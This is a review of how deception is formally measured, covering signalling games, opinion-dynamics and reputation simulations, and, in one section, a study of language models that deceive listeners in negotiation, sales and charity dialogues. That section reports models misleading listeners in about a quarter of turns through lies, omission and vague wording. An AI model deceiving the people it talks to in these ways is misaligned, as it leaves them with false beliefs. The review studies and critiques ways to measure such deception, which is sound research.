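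The amphibious female in the second version meets these conditions, but less clearly than Fallis and Lewis suggest. The male takes her to the beach, and she earns 10, whether or not the signal misleads him. Fallis and Lewis answer that many of the game's equilibria involve misleading signals. That explains why such signals are common, but it does not show that she gains by misleading him.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises a different problem for definitions based on effects. Martínez treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, and finds that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative ways of managing it as deceptive. A modeller who applied the definition to a team of agents with few signals available might therefore report deception where no agent was exploiting another.

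### Mimicry in numbers

In a simplified version of the firefly's problem, 80 percent of the fireflies that a prey animal encounters are potential mates and 20 percent are predators. Mates always flash, and predators flash with probability q. If the prey knows q, then Bayes' rule gives its credence after a flash:

P(predator | flash) = 0.2q / (0.8 + 0.2q)

When q is 0.5, 1,000 encounters produce 800 flashes from mates and 100 from predators. One flash in nine comes from a predator, so seeing a flash lowers the prey's credence in "predator" from 0.20 to 0.11, even when a predator produced the flash.

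| q | Flashes from predators per 1,000 encounters | Credence in "predator" after a flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.20 |

Suppose the prey approaches whenever this credence is below 0.25. Because mates always flash, a predator that stays silent reveals itself and catches nothing, while one that flashes gets a meal. When q is 0.5, the predator's flash is therefore deceptive on Fallis and Lewis's account, because it misleads the prey and benefits the predator in a way that favours more flashing.

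When q reaches 1, every firefly flashes, so the prey learns nothing from a flash and its credence stays at the correct value of 0.20. It still approaches, and predators catch twice as many prey as they did when q was 0.5. No flash is deceptive, because none makes the prey less accurate. The count of misleading flashes would therefore fall from 198 per 1,000 encounters when q is 0.99 to none when q is 1. A modeller could avoid this jump by adding up how far the misleading flashes shift the prey's credence. That total peaks when a little under half of the predators flash and then declines smoothly to zero, while the number of prey caught keeps rising.

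### When every predator flashes

In 2019, Fallis and Lewis accepted that universal mimicry is not deceptive. In the full story, another possible state is that there is no firefly in the area, so the flash rules out a false state, as the empty cup does. They say the predator is sneaky but only fails to reveal the whole truth. By 2021 they had changed their answer. Their paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* gives a new account of the propositional content of signals, on which the mimic does mislead and deceive the receiver.

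Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett propose one way to give a signal such content. On their proposal, as *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explains it, a signal gets its meaning from the parts of the game where sender and receiver share an interest. Mates and prey both gain when the prey recognises a mate, so the flash means "mate", and a predator's flash is false however many predators use it. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) also counts the firefly as deceptive. On its account, a trait deceives if its function is to cause the same representation in the receiver as the thing it copies would, but with false content. *Photuris* flashes have that function at any value of q.

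The second answer fits ordinary usage better, and it explains why the predator copies this flash and no other. But it measures whether the signal is false under its assigned meaning, not whether the prey is misled. When q is 1, the prey's credence is accurate before and after the flash, even though 200 signals per 1,000 encounters are false. A modeller can record both the number of false signals and their total effect on the prey's credences, which is zero in this case. Likewise, in a market where every dealer calls every car sound, the false claims have no total effect on buyers' credences.

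Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose view Fallis and Lewis also discuss, counts a use of a signal as deceptive if its becoming more common would undermine the receiver's response. Suppose the prey stops approaching once its credence in "predator" exceeds 0.15. This happens when q passes about 0.71, so a predator's flash is deceptive when q is 0.5. With the earlier limit of 0.25, the prey approaches at every q, and the same flash is not deceptive. Whether the flash is deceptive therefore depends on how much risk the prey will accept, even though the flash has the same effect on its credence in both cases.

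Whether a measure records deception can also depend on how finely the modeller divides the states. In an example from a comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. An evil liar tells you that he is good. If the states are "good" and "evil", your credence in the truth falls from 0.51 to 0.04. If "evil liar" is a separate state, your credence in it rises from 0.02 to 0.04, because truthful evil people would not have said they were good. A measure based only on credence in the true state records deception in the first case and an improvement in the second, while the Brier score worsens in both.

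### Regret and misalignment in dialogue

In the firefly game, the modeller chooses the states and can calculate the receiver's credences. In conversations between language models, researchers instead have to specify the facts at issue and estimate what the listener believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for pairs of models, in which one plays a speaker with private information and the other plays a listener whose prompt gives no hint of deception.

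They represent the truth as a list of facts, φ, with 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. The listener's beliefs after the speaker's t-th utterance form a matching list, bₜ. Let d be the distance between two lists, found by adding up the differences between their entries and ignoring signs. If the speaker makes n utterances, then:

deceptive regret = [d(b₁, b₀) + d(b₂, b₁) + ... + d(bₙ, bₙ₋₁)] / n

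belief misalignment = [d(φ, bₙ) − d(φ, b₀)] / n

Regret is the average distance the listener's beliefs move per utterance. Misalignment is how much further from the truth those beliefs end up per utterance. Abdulhai and colleagues took regret from earlier work and proposed misalignment because regret doesn't take the truth into account.

The dealer and buyer example has one fact, "the car is sound", and one utterance, which raises the buyer's credence in that fact from 0.5 to 0.8.

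| | Faulty car (φ = 0) | Sound car (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the truth after | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Regret is the same in both columns because it does not account for direction. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who truthfully tells a buyer that a house has no garage or basement, when the buyer had assumed it had both. The seller's misalignment is −0.67, but the regret is 2 on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 2.5 in this task, so regret would rank this honest seller among the most deceptive.

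The misalignment formula can also understate deception. Only the first and last beliefs affect the total, so the score is negative if a dealer convinces a buyer that a faulty car is sound, takes a deposit and then admits the fault. Making the hearer's beliefs more accurate on one fact offsets making them less accurate on another, so a seller who corrects two trivial errors can lie about the size of the house and still score below zero. The formula also divides by the number of utterances, so a lie that scores 0.3 in a one-line exchange scores 0.03 if the dealer adds nine lines of small talk.

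### Four tasks and eight models

Abdulhai and colleagues generated about 24,000 dialogues in four tasks:

- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus.
- Two agents bargain over books, hats and balls that each values differently.

The speakers were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, four versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 27B and a Mistral model, none of them near the frontier today.

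Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared their ratings with misalignment, regret and three measures in which another language model judges each utterance, to find out which measure best matches human judgement.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
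| Deception count: share of utterances judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count: share of utterances judged false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating: average score from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Misalignment did best, but its lead over regret is small for 60 dialogues. A standard 95 percent interval around 0.788 would run from about 0.67 to 0.87. Regret did surprisingly well for a measure that can't distinguish an honest seller from a dishonest one, perhaps because few of the dialogues contained an honest speaker correcting a badly mistaken listener.

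The paper's headline result is that models deceive in about 26 percent of turns without being instructed to. This figure matches the average of the deception counts in the four tasks, so it seems to be based on the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The misalignment measure can't produce a percentage of turns because it gives one score for a whole conversation.

The reported misalignment scores are hard to interpret because they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the house task, the raw scores mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. A raw score of 0 means that the buyer ended no further from the truth than he began, and it becomes 0.67 if the rescaling is linear over that range. The average rescaled score was 0.42, which would mean that the typical seller left the buyer better informed.

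A further doubt comes from the house task, where five of the eight models scored higher when told to be honest than when told to lie. The large instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.75 when told to be honest, 0.68 with neither instruction and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models resist the instruction to lie, and that models told to be truthful may overcorrect. Alternatively, the score in this task may depend on something other than lying, such as how much the seller says.

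### Training against the measure

Abdulhai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to train a small Llama model on the house task. The version they rewarded for low misalignment scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. They report this as a 77.6 percent reduction in deception.

A percentage reduction only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero, and the rescaled score doesn't have one. If the rescaling was linear, the raw scores fell from about −0.27 to about −0.84, which means both models left buyers closer to the truth and the trained model did so by more. That would still be a real improvement, but it would be wrong to describe it as "77.6 percent less deception".

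With this improvement, the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which Abdulhai and colleagues do not regard as a significant sacrifice. Ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues reached a misalignment of 0.25 and kept the reward at 0.52, so a designer who cares about both might prefer it.

### Reading the listener's beliefs

All of these scores depend on a language model's estimate of what the listener believes. The estimates are whole numbers, so a buyer whose credence is 0.5 has to count as either believing or disbelieving the claim. If the program rounds 0.5 up, the dealer's claim that a faulty car is sound is scored as having no effect on the buyer, and if it rounds down, the claim is scored as having the largest possible effect. Abdulhai and colleagues also give the judging model the true facts, which may affect its estimate of what the listener believes.

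One of their own examples shows the problem. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and avoids mentioning that the charity has no dedicated team and has not yet helped 100 children. The deception count is 0 because nothing the worker says is false, but misalignment is 0.25. They take this as evidence that misalignment detects deception by omission.

The estimated beliefs don't support that explanation. The donor already believed in the team and the 100 children before the conversation began, so those errors add nothing to the score. The score rises because, in the final estimate, the donor has also come to believe falsely that the charity has high administrative costs and that it isn't planning a community kitchen, although the worker has talked about the kitchen throughout. The measure gives the expected result here, but apparently because of an error in estimating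 the donor's beliefs.

Omission and vague wording can also create false beliefs. In another of their examples, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer leaves wrongly believing that it has one. Only a measure of the customer's beliefs can detect this, so the quality of that estimate matters most in such cases.

### Honest errors and failed lies

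A dealer who sincerely believes that a faulty car is sound raises the buyer's belief that it is sound from 0.5 to 0.8, the same misalignment of 0.3 that a liar would produce. The signalling accounts are a little better because they also require the sender to benefit, but they still don't distinguish the sincere dealer from the liar, since both earn the same commission.

*AI Deception* addresses this in its formal definition, which is narrower than its informal summary and requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, whether or not the receiver's belief is false. Under this definition, neither the sincere dealer nor the salesman who believes in his worthless remedy is deceiving anyone. However, the definition depends on the signaller's belief, which definitions based on effects were supposed to avoid. When that belief can't be observed, the survey suggests treating a false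 signal as more likely to be strategic if it becomes more frequent as it becomes more profitable, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. An experimenter could raise the dealer's commission and see whether the errors increase.

Failed lies cause the opposite problem. The carpenter who could judge the parquet floor for himself kept his true belief, so the estate agent's lie has a misalignment of 0. If the hearer is distrustful, the score can fall below zero. If a dealer calls a faulty car sound and the buyer's credence drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the lie scores −0.2, as a helpful statement would. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that sceptical listeners lower the score, and they avoid the problem by using trusting ones. In a simulation where agents learn whom to distrust, measured deception could fall steadily even if the liars kept lying just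 as often.

### The choice of baseline

Both of Abdulhai and colleagues' measures compare the listener's state with the same listener's earlier state. Suppose a car is faulty and the buyer's credence that it is sound starts at 0.5. During the conversation, the buyer reads an inspection report that would, on its own, have lowered this to 0.2. The dealer says the car is sound, and the credence stays at 0.5. If the dealer had told the truth, it would have dropped to 0.1.

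| Baseline | Credence at the baseline | Effect of the dealer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer before the conversation | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same conversation with the dealer silent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The same conversation with an honest dealer | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A buyer who knows that the car is faulty | 0 | 0.5 |

Belief misalignment uses the first baseline, so it misses a dealer who keeps a buyer from learning the truth. Skyrms's test of benefit applies the last baseline to payoffs, which is why a blunder counted as deception. The silent dealer is the best baseline for measuring the statement's effect, and the honest dealer is the best for measuring what the buyer lost through the dishonesty. With language-model agents, using either baseline requires repeating the encounter many times, because the same prompts can produce a different conversation each time.

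## Honesty as a parameter in models of opinion

Some researchers in opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another, give every agent a private opinion that the other agents cannot see and a declared opinion that they respond to. The agent counts as lying if the two differ, and the size of the difference measures its dishonesty. This measure does not depend on the listener, whereas how far a dealer's false statement shifts a buyer's beliefs depends on the buyer.

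An honesty parameter lets a modeller make a whole simulated society more or less honest by changing one number. But people declare opinions they don't hold for many reasons, including tact, fear and a wish to reach agreement, and the model represents all of these in the same way, as a gap between an agent's held and declared opinions.

### Prosocial and antisocial lies

Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, used two opinions per agent to study whether lying breaks up a society. Each agent has a private opinion x on some topic, from −1 (total disagreement) to +1 (total agreement). It sends a separate message to each of its neighbours in a network, and its declared opinion y is the average of those messages. If s is the speaker and h the hearer, then:

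message = τ × xₛ ± (1 − τ) × yₕ

The honesty parameter τ is the same for every agent. When τ is 1, speakers report their private opinions. When τ is 1/2, they mix their own opinion equally with the hearer's declared one, and when τ is 0, they ignore their own opinion. The plus sign in the formula produces prosocial lies, which move the message towards the hearer's opinion, and the minus sign produces antisocial lies, which move it away. Each run contains only one kind of lie. As an exception to the formula, agents always tell the truth to a neighbour with whom they share another neighbour.

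The hearer adds up what its neighbours tell it, multiplies the sum by the strength of its own opinion, |xₕ|, and moves its private opinion in that direction. The declared opinions of more distant agents also have some influence, which some agents follow and others resist. An opinion that reaches −1 or +1 stays there.

Opinions also change the network. The link between two agents gains or loses weight at a rate proportional to:

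T = |(xₛ + xₕ)/2 + 3(yₛ + yₕ)/2| − 1

When a link's weight falls to zero, the program removes it. At intervals it creates the same number of new links, starting with the agents that have the fewest neighbours.

### One exchange between two neighbours

Suppose Ben is mildly against a new road, with a private opinion of −0.4, and Ada is strongly for it, with private and declared opinions of 0.8. Ben talks only to Ada, so they have no neighbour in common and his declared opinion is whatever he tells her.

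| Ben's behaviour | Message to Ada | Gap from his private opinion | Push on Ada's opinion | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (τ = 1) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.2 |
| Prosocial, τ = 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| Antisocial, τ = 1/2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.48 | −0.5 |
| Prosocial, τ = 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Antisocial, τ = 0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.64 | −0.8 |

Ben's prosocial lies are three times as large as his antisocial ones because he has to switch sides to express agreement, but only has to exaggerate a real disagreement to express opposition. If his private opinion were −0.8, his antisocial message at τ = 0 would be true, even though τ = 0 is supposed to represent total dishonesty.

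Iñiguez and colleagues intended honesty to strengthen links, but T has no term for the gap between private and declared opinion. It depends mostly on whether the two agents agree in public. If Ben is honest, T is −0.2 and his link with Ada weakens, while the half-honest prosocial lie raises T to 0.7. If he had sincerely changed his opinion to 0.2, T would have been 1.0, so pretending to agree raises T three quarters as much as real agreement would.

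This is hard to see from the names Iñiguez and colleagues give the extreme cases. When two agents hold opposite views but declare the same one, T is 2, and they call this a truthful divergence of opinion, although one agent must be misstating its view. When both declare opposite views, T is −1, and they describe the case as involving deception, but two honest agents who openly disagree also get −1.

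### What lying did to the networks

Each run started from a random network with random opinions. Iñiguez and colleagues illustrated the results with networks of 50 agents, and averaged 10 runs of 200 agents for each point on their curves.

With prosocial lies and τ = 1/2, the network separated into two large communities of about equal size, weakly linked through undecided agents. At τ = 0, these communities broke into small cliques. Antisocial lies fragmented the network more, leaving small communities with few connections at τ = 1/2 and isolating almost every agent at τ = 0. Iñiguez and colleagues conclude that antisocial lies may destroy a society's cohesion and that prosocial lies may enhance it.

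The first half of this conclusion follows almost directly from T, since contradicting a neighbour in public weakens the link. The evidence for the second half is weak. More prosocial lying slightly reduced the number of undecided agents, but it split the two large communities into smaller ones. It also made little difference to the clustering coefficient, the chance that two neighbours of the same agent are linked.

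Antisocial lies raised that coefficient enormously, which Iñiguez and colleagues interpret as a society splitting into small, close-knit groups that oppose one another. The rule for replacing links may explain part of this. If lies have destroyed 45 links, the program takes the 10 agents with the fewest neighbours and links each of them to the other nine, which creates 45 links. The program therefore builds a larger close-knit group when lies destroy more links.

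They also asked which agents gain from lying, using 1,000 runs with τ at 0. They measured an agent's deception as |x − y|, the gap between its private opinion and the average of its messages. Honest agents belonged to tight groups but had low betweenness centrality, meaning few of the shortest paths between other agents ran through them. Moderately deceptive agents had the highest centrality and linked different groups, while the most deceptive were on the margins of the network.

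Every agent in these runs follows the same rule, so its position in the network determines how much it lies. The runs therefore do not show that moderate lying makes an agent central. An agent whose neighbours all know one another must tell all of them the truth, so members of tight groups are honest by definition. A bridge lies to its neighbours because they do not know one another.

Averaging the messages also makes agents that bridge two camps look moderate. Suppose an agent with a private opinion of +1 has as many neighbours at −1 as at +1. If it tells each of them what they already think, its declared opinion is 0 and its deception is 1, half the maximum. If its private opinion were 0, every message it sent would be false, but its deception would be 0 and it would count as honest. Recording the gap between each message and the private opinion would avoid this.

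### Lies of different sizes

In the 2014 model, agents could not choose whether to lie. Barrio, Govezensky and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks*, let them weigh honesty against lying in every exchange. A speaker considers four quantities:

- The gain from honesty is prestige, measured by how many neighbours the speaker has compared with other agents.
- The cost of honesty is half the distance between the speaker's private opinion and the hearer's declared one.
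- The gain from lying is larger if the lie is close to the speaker's own declared opinion, so that it is hard to discover, and close to what the hearer has just told the speaker.
- The cost of lying is the lie's distance from the speaker's private opinion multiplied by its distance from the hearer's declared opinion.

The speaker tells the truth if honesty has the higher net value, and otherwise sends what Barrio and colleagues call the optimal lie. In one of the cases they solve, the optimal lie is the midpoint between the speaker's private opinion and the hearer's declared one. For Ben and Ada, the midpoint is 0.2, the same message as the half-honest prosocial lie.

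The problem with this solution is that the midpoint has the highest cost of any lie between the two opinions. Its cost is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whereas repeating Ada's 0.8 back to her would have a cost of zero, because one of the two distances would be zero. In that case the gain from lying is the same for nearby messages, so it can't offset the midpoint's higher cost. In some of the supplement's examples, the chosen lie is the one that compares best with honesty, so it is unclear which rule the simulations followed.

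Barrio and colleagues also changed the definition of an antisocial lie. They call a lie prosocial if it is closer to the hearer's declared opinion than to its opposite, and antisocial otherwise. If Ben's private opinion were −1, the midpoint between it and Ada's declared opinion of 0.8 would be −0.1. Declaring −0.1 would bring him 0.9 closer to Ada than the truth would, but the lie would count as antisocial because −0.1 is closer to −0.8 than to 0.8.

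Another parameter, e, sets society's tolerance of lies. At e = 1 lies go unpunished, and at e = 0 the link loses weight in proportion to the size of each lie. The program compares each message directly with the speaker's private opinion, so agents don't have to detect lies. When Ben says 0.2, his link with Ada gains weight at a rate of 0.4 without punishment. Full punishment subtracts 0.6, which leaves −0.2, the same rate as if he had been honest. If Ben had other neighbours, one lie would shift his declared opinion by less, and the punishment would then be larger than the gain from lying.

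Barrio and colleagues simulated networks of 100, 200 and 500 agents. Network size made no qualitative difference, so they report averages over 300 runs with 100 agents. Nearly half the agents told prosocial lies in less than 10 percent of their exchanges, and about a fifth lied all the time. Antisocial lies were rare. Punishment had little effect, with slightly fewer agents always honest under full punishment (2.7 percent) than without it (3.5 percent). Lies made up about 53 percent of exchanges, which Barrio and colleagues compare with a study of people's everyday lies.

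As in the 2014 study, honest agents formed tight groups and liars connected them. But this time no rule required honesty within groups, so the result is better evidence that lying is associated with connecting groups. Agents whose lies were no larger than 0.1 could belong to tighter groups than honest agents did.

The account of which agents gain centrality is inconsistent. According to the text, under full punishment only prosocial liars did better than honest agents, and only if their lies were very small. According to the graph's caption, agents who told both kinds of lie had the advantage at most lie sizes, and according to the conclusion, sizeable antisocial lies brought the greatest advantage. That last claim would be hard to interpret even if the other two were consistent with it, because a lie can count as antisocial while moving towards the hearer.

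### The ratio of truth to lies

Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues (2021), in *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure*, define honesty by how well an agent resists pressure. Each agent has a private opinion of 0 or 1, such as support for one of two parties, which never changes. At every step it declares 0 or 1 to all its neighbours. The odds that it tells the truth depend on what it has heard so far:

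truth : lie ≈ γ × (declarations that match its private opinion) : (declarations that contradict it)

The honesty parameter γ is the ratio of truth to lies when an agent is under neutral pressure, meaning it has heard both opinions equally often. If γ is 3, the agent tells the truth three times out of four under neutral pressure. If it has heard nine declarations against its own opinion for every one in favor, it tells the truth only one time in four.

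Jadbabaie and colleagues proved what happens in the long run when everyone hears everyone else and γ is above 1. The table applies their formulas to γ = 3.

| Share of agents in the minority | Majority agents telling the truth | Minority agents telling the truth | Declarations supporting the minority | Declarations that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87.5% | 56.3% | 30% | 25% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
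| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If the majority outnumbers the minority by more than γ to 1, the minority ends up lying all the time. Below that ratio, an outside observer who knows γ can calculate the true split of opinion from what people declare. For example, if γ is 3 and the minority is 40 percent of the population, only 30 percent of declarations support the minority opinion, but the observer can recover the true share as (0.3 × (γ − 1) + 1)/(γ + 1) = 0.4. A 20 percent minority ends up always lying, so the observer can conclude only that the majority is at least 75 percent.

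Unless the majority is above the limit, the overall share of lies is always 1/(γ + 1), however the population divides. Reporting that 25 percent of declarations were lies would therefore only restate that γ is 3. The substantive result is that the minority tells a larger share of the lies as it shrinks.

The proofs assume that γ is the same for every agent, that the observer knows it, and that private opinions are fixed. Jadbabaie and colleagues acknowledge that real opinions don't meet these conditions.

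### Lying that agents learn

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, have no honesty parameter. Their agents, trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), try to work out which of two answers, 0 or 1, is correct. Some or all of them receive a noisy private clue. In each of 20 rounds, every agent sees its neighbours' previous guesses and then guesses 0, guesses 1 or stays silent. Its reward is:

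α × accuracy + (1 − α) × conformity

An agent's accuracy score is 0.1 for a correct guess, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Its conformity score, averaged over its neighbours, is 0.1 for matching a neighbour's guess, −0.2 for contradicting it or for guessing while the neighbour is silent, and 0 for staying silent. The researchers set the weight on conformity, 1 − α, and the agents learn whether lying raises their score.

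The reward formula largely determines when an agent lies. Suppose an agent is certain that the answer is 1, but all its neighbours guess 0. In the current round alone, guessing 0 earns 0.1 − 0.3α, guessing 1 earns 0.3α − 0.2, and silence earns nothing. The agent does best by lying if α is below 1/3, by staying silent if α is between 1/3 and 2/3, and by telling the truth if α is above 2/3. Agents that plan ahead may act differently, since a guess now can change what the neighbours guess later.

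Seier and colleagues needed to know what the agents believed in order to count lies. They added an output to the neural network that controls the agents and trained it to estimate the correct answer from each agent's internal state, without changing how the agent acts. An agent is lying if it guesses the opposite of this estimate. Silence never counts as a lie, even when the agent is withholding a correct answer.

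They trained agents on three networks: 1,000 users of the social media site Bluesky, 475 members of the US Congress on X, and 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They evaluated nine trained populations on 200 episodes each. Lying was rare when α was above 0.5 and became more common as the weight on conformity increased, especially in the two larger networks. In one episode on the Congress network, most agents in one cluster guessed wrong although their estimates were right.

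The estimate is a number between the two answers, and the definition apparently counts a guess as a lie whenever the estimate is closer to the other answer. An agent whose estimate is 0.51 therefore lies if it guesses 0, just as one whose estimate is 0.95 does. The first agent hardly has a view and would be closer to bullshitting. When α is 0, no agent receives a clue, so agents have nothing to believe and a count of lies is meaningless.

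Seier and colleagues checked the estimates against the clues that lying agents had received. As expected, these clues tended to point away from the majority's final guess. But only 14 percent of agents in the Bluesky network and 8 percent in the Congress network received a clue, so the check covers few of the agents in those networks.

### Whether these are lies

The table below compares the four models with the traditional conditions for lying.

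| Model | Statement | Speaker's belief that it is false | Addressee | Intention that the hearer believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iñiguez and colleagues | A number expressing an opinion | Any gap from the private opinion | One neighbour | None |
| Barrio and colleagues | A number expressing an opinion | Any gap from the private opinion | One neighbour | Partly, as a payoff for seeming similar and avoiding discovery |
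| Jadbabaie and colleagues | 0 or 1 | The opposite of the private opinion | All neighbours | None |
| Seier and colleagues | A guess of 0 or 1 | The opposite of the estimated belief | All neighbours | None, only a reward for matching |

All four models have addressees and something that could count as a statement, but it is less clear that they meet the belief condition. In the first three, messages express attitudes, and no fact about the world makes an attitude true, so a message can be false only as a report of what the speaker thinks. If Ben tells Ada 0.2 as a compromise they could both accept, he isn't reporting his opinion, so he hasn't lied about it.

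Politeness raises a similar difficulty. Iñiguez and colleagues mention small societies in which people give the answer they think the questioner would like, because other answers seem rude. If everyone knows this custom, nobody takes the answers as sincere. But in the paper's model, a polite answer moves the hearer's private opinion as far as a sincere one.

These models almost entirely lack the intention condition. The agents in Barrio and colleagues' model come closest to meeting it, because they gain by appearing to agree and by avoiding discovery. In this they resemble the crime boss who wants his henchman to be wrong about what the boss thinks. But the agents only compare distances between numbers and do not represent what the hearer will conclude.

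One way to test the label "lie" is to replace it with "a declared opinion that differs from the private one" and see which conclusions still hold. Jadbabaie and colleagues' conclusions all do, because their theorems are about inferring private opinions from public ones and hold whether people conceal their opinions out of deceit or fear.

The network results of Iñiguez and colleagues also remain valid as findings about agreeing with neighbours and contradicting them, but they don't support the broader claim that some lies may be essential to the smooth running of society. Iñiguez and colleagues define prosocial lies as those that help others, and class lies told to save face or avoid disapproval as antisocial. But someone who fears disapproval usually pretends to agree, which is prosocial under their formula. The simulations therefore can't show that selfish lies divide a society while kind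 ones hold it together.

Punishment makes the term "honesty" more meaningful in Barrio and colleagues' model, because a false declaration can then leave a speaker worse off than a sincere change of mind. But tolerance made so little difference to the results that most of them would still hold if described as findings about selective agreement.

"Lie" fits best in the model of Seier and colleagues, where the agents guess about a fact and the researchers estimate what each agent believes about it. They measured accuracy against the correct answer, so their finding that strong conformity made the two social media networks less accurate doesn't depend on whether the agents were lying, but their description of the agents as dishonest does. Every agent learned under the same reward, so when α is low, a guess is mostly an attempt to match the neighbours, and other agents have little reason to take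 it as sincere. To test whether an agent intends to influence its neighbours, a researcher could fix their later guesses in advance. If the agent still gave the false answer, it would be fitting in rather than trying to make anyone believe it.

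## Deception under reputation and selection

In the opinion models, an agent could lose its links with others by lying, but lying never made its next statement less credible. In reputation models, agents keep track of who seems to have lied and discount what those agents say. In evolutionary models, agents copy the strategies that earn the highest payoffs, so the number of liars rises or falls with the payoff from lying.

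### The Reputation Game Simulation

In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021) simulated agents that talk only about how honest each of them is. Every agent has a fixed honesty between 0 and 1, the probability that a given message states what the agent believes. An agent with an honesty of 0.8 lies in about one of every five messages. Agents don't know anyone's honesty, including their own, so they have to estimate one another's from what they hear.

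Each estimate is a record of two numbers, (μ, λ), roughly the honest statements and the lies that one agent attributes to another. The speaker's reputation with a hearer is:

reputation = (μ + 1) / (μ + λ + 2)

This is the rule that set the player's trust in the coin simulation, except that it counts honest and dishonest statements instead of true and false ones. All records start at (0, 0), which gives a reputation of 0.5.

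In each round, every agent starts one conversation. It picks a partner and any agent to discuss, including itself or the partner. Both state a record for the agent under discussion and then update their own records. The agents can be right or wrong about an agent's honesty because it is a fact about the simulated world, unlike an attitude towards a new road.

### How an agent builds a lie

An honest agent sends its own record of the topic. A lying agent sends a distorted version of what it estimates the hearer's record to be. It increases the record's first number to praise itself or a friend, and the second to discredit an enemy. A friend is an agent whose latest comment about the liar was more favourable than the median comment from the others, and an enemy is one whose comment was less favourable.

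Suppose an agent called Red has a record of (3, 8) for itself, which gives it a reputation of 0.31. Red thinks that Cyan's record of Red is (4, 6), which gives a reputation of 0.42. If Red is honest, it sends (3, 8). If it lies, it might send (7, 6), which gives a reputation of 0.53. The lie is close to what Cyan already thinks, so Cyan is less likely to notice it.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the agents around Red disagree. Each agent measures a message's surprise by how much accepting it would change the agent's beliefs. It stores its last ten surprise values and uses their median as a scale. Red assumes that Cyan's scale is similar to its own, so Red tells bigger lies when the messages it has recently received were more surprising.

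Enßlin and colleagues define a lie as a message that differs from the speaker's recorded belief. But the program determines whether an agent will lie before it constructs the message, and the message may still match that belief. At the start of a run, all recorded beliefs are (0, 0). An agent that does not yet have friends or enemies adds no distortion when it lies about someone else, so its "lie" is (0, 0), the same as its honest message. Researchers would count such messages as lies if they relied on the program's lie setting, but not if they compared messages with beliefs.

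### How a receiver weighs a message

The receiver estimates the probability y that the message is honest, using Bayes' rule:

y = 1 / (1 + R × (1/reputation − 1))

R is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the message were a lie than if it were honest. Three things determine it for an ordinary agent:

- Speakers blush in 10 percent of their lies and never when they are honest. If the speaker blushes, R is infinite and y is 0.
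- If a speaker describes itself as less honest than the receiver thought, the receiver treats this as a confession. R is 0 and y is 1.
- Otherwise, R = 0.9 × S²/2, where S is the surprise of the message divided by the receiver's scale.

If the speaker's reputation is 0.57 and the message is three times as surprising as usual, R is 4.05 and the receiver gives the message about a 25 percent chance of being honest. The same message from a speaker with a reputation of 0.9 gets a 69 percent chance. A message that would not change the receiver's opinion has a surprise of 0, so the receiver is certain it is honest. A liar that repeats the receiver's opinion without blushing therefore gets full credit for an honest statement.

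Enßlin and colleagues compared these ordinary agents with simpler and more sophisticated ones. Naive agents believe everything, and uncritical agents ignore how surprising a message is. Smart agents also judge whether a message looks more like the speaker's real opinion or like what the speaker wants them to believe.

### One update

Suppose a hearer's record of a speaker is (7, 5), which gives a reputation of 0.57. The speaker praises itself for the first time with the message (23, 1), which claims a reputation of 0.92. If the message is honest, the hearer should add its numbers to the record and count one more honest statement, giving (31, 6). If it is a lie, the hearer should ignore its numbers and count one more lie, giving (7, 6).

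A hearer that is unsure should believe a mixture of the two, weighted by y. But an agent can store only one pair of numbers for each agent, so the program finds the pair that loses the least information. Enßlin and colleagues report the resulting records for three values of y:

| Probability that the message is honest (y) | New record | New reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (31, 6) | 0.82 |
| 0.57 | (4.0, 1.2) | 0.69 |
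| 0.1 | (4.6, 3.3) | 0.57 |

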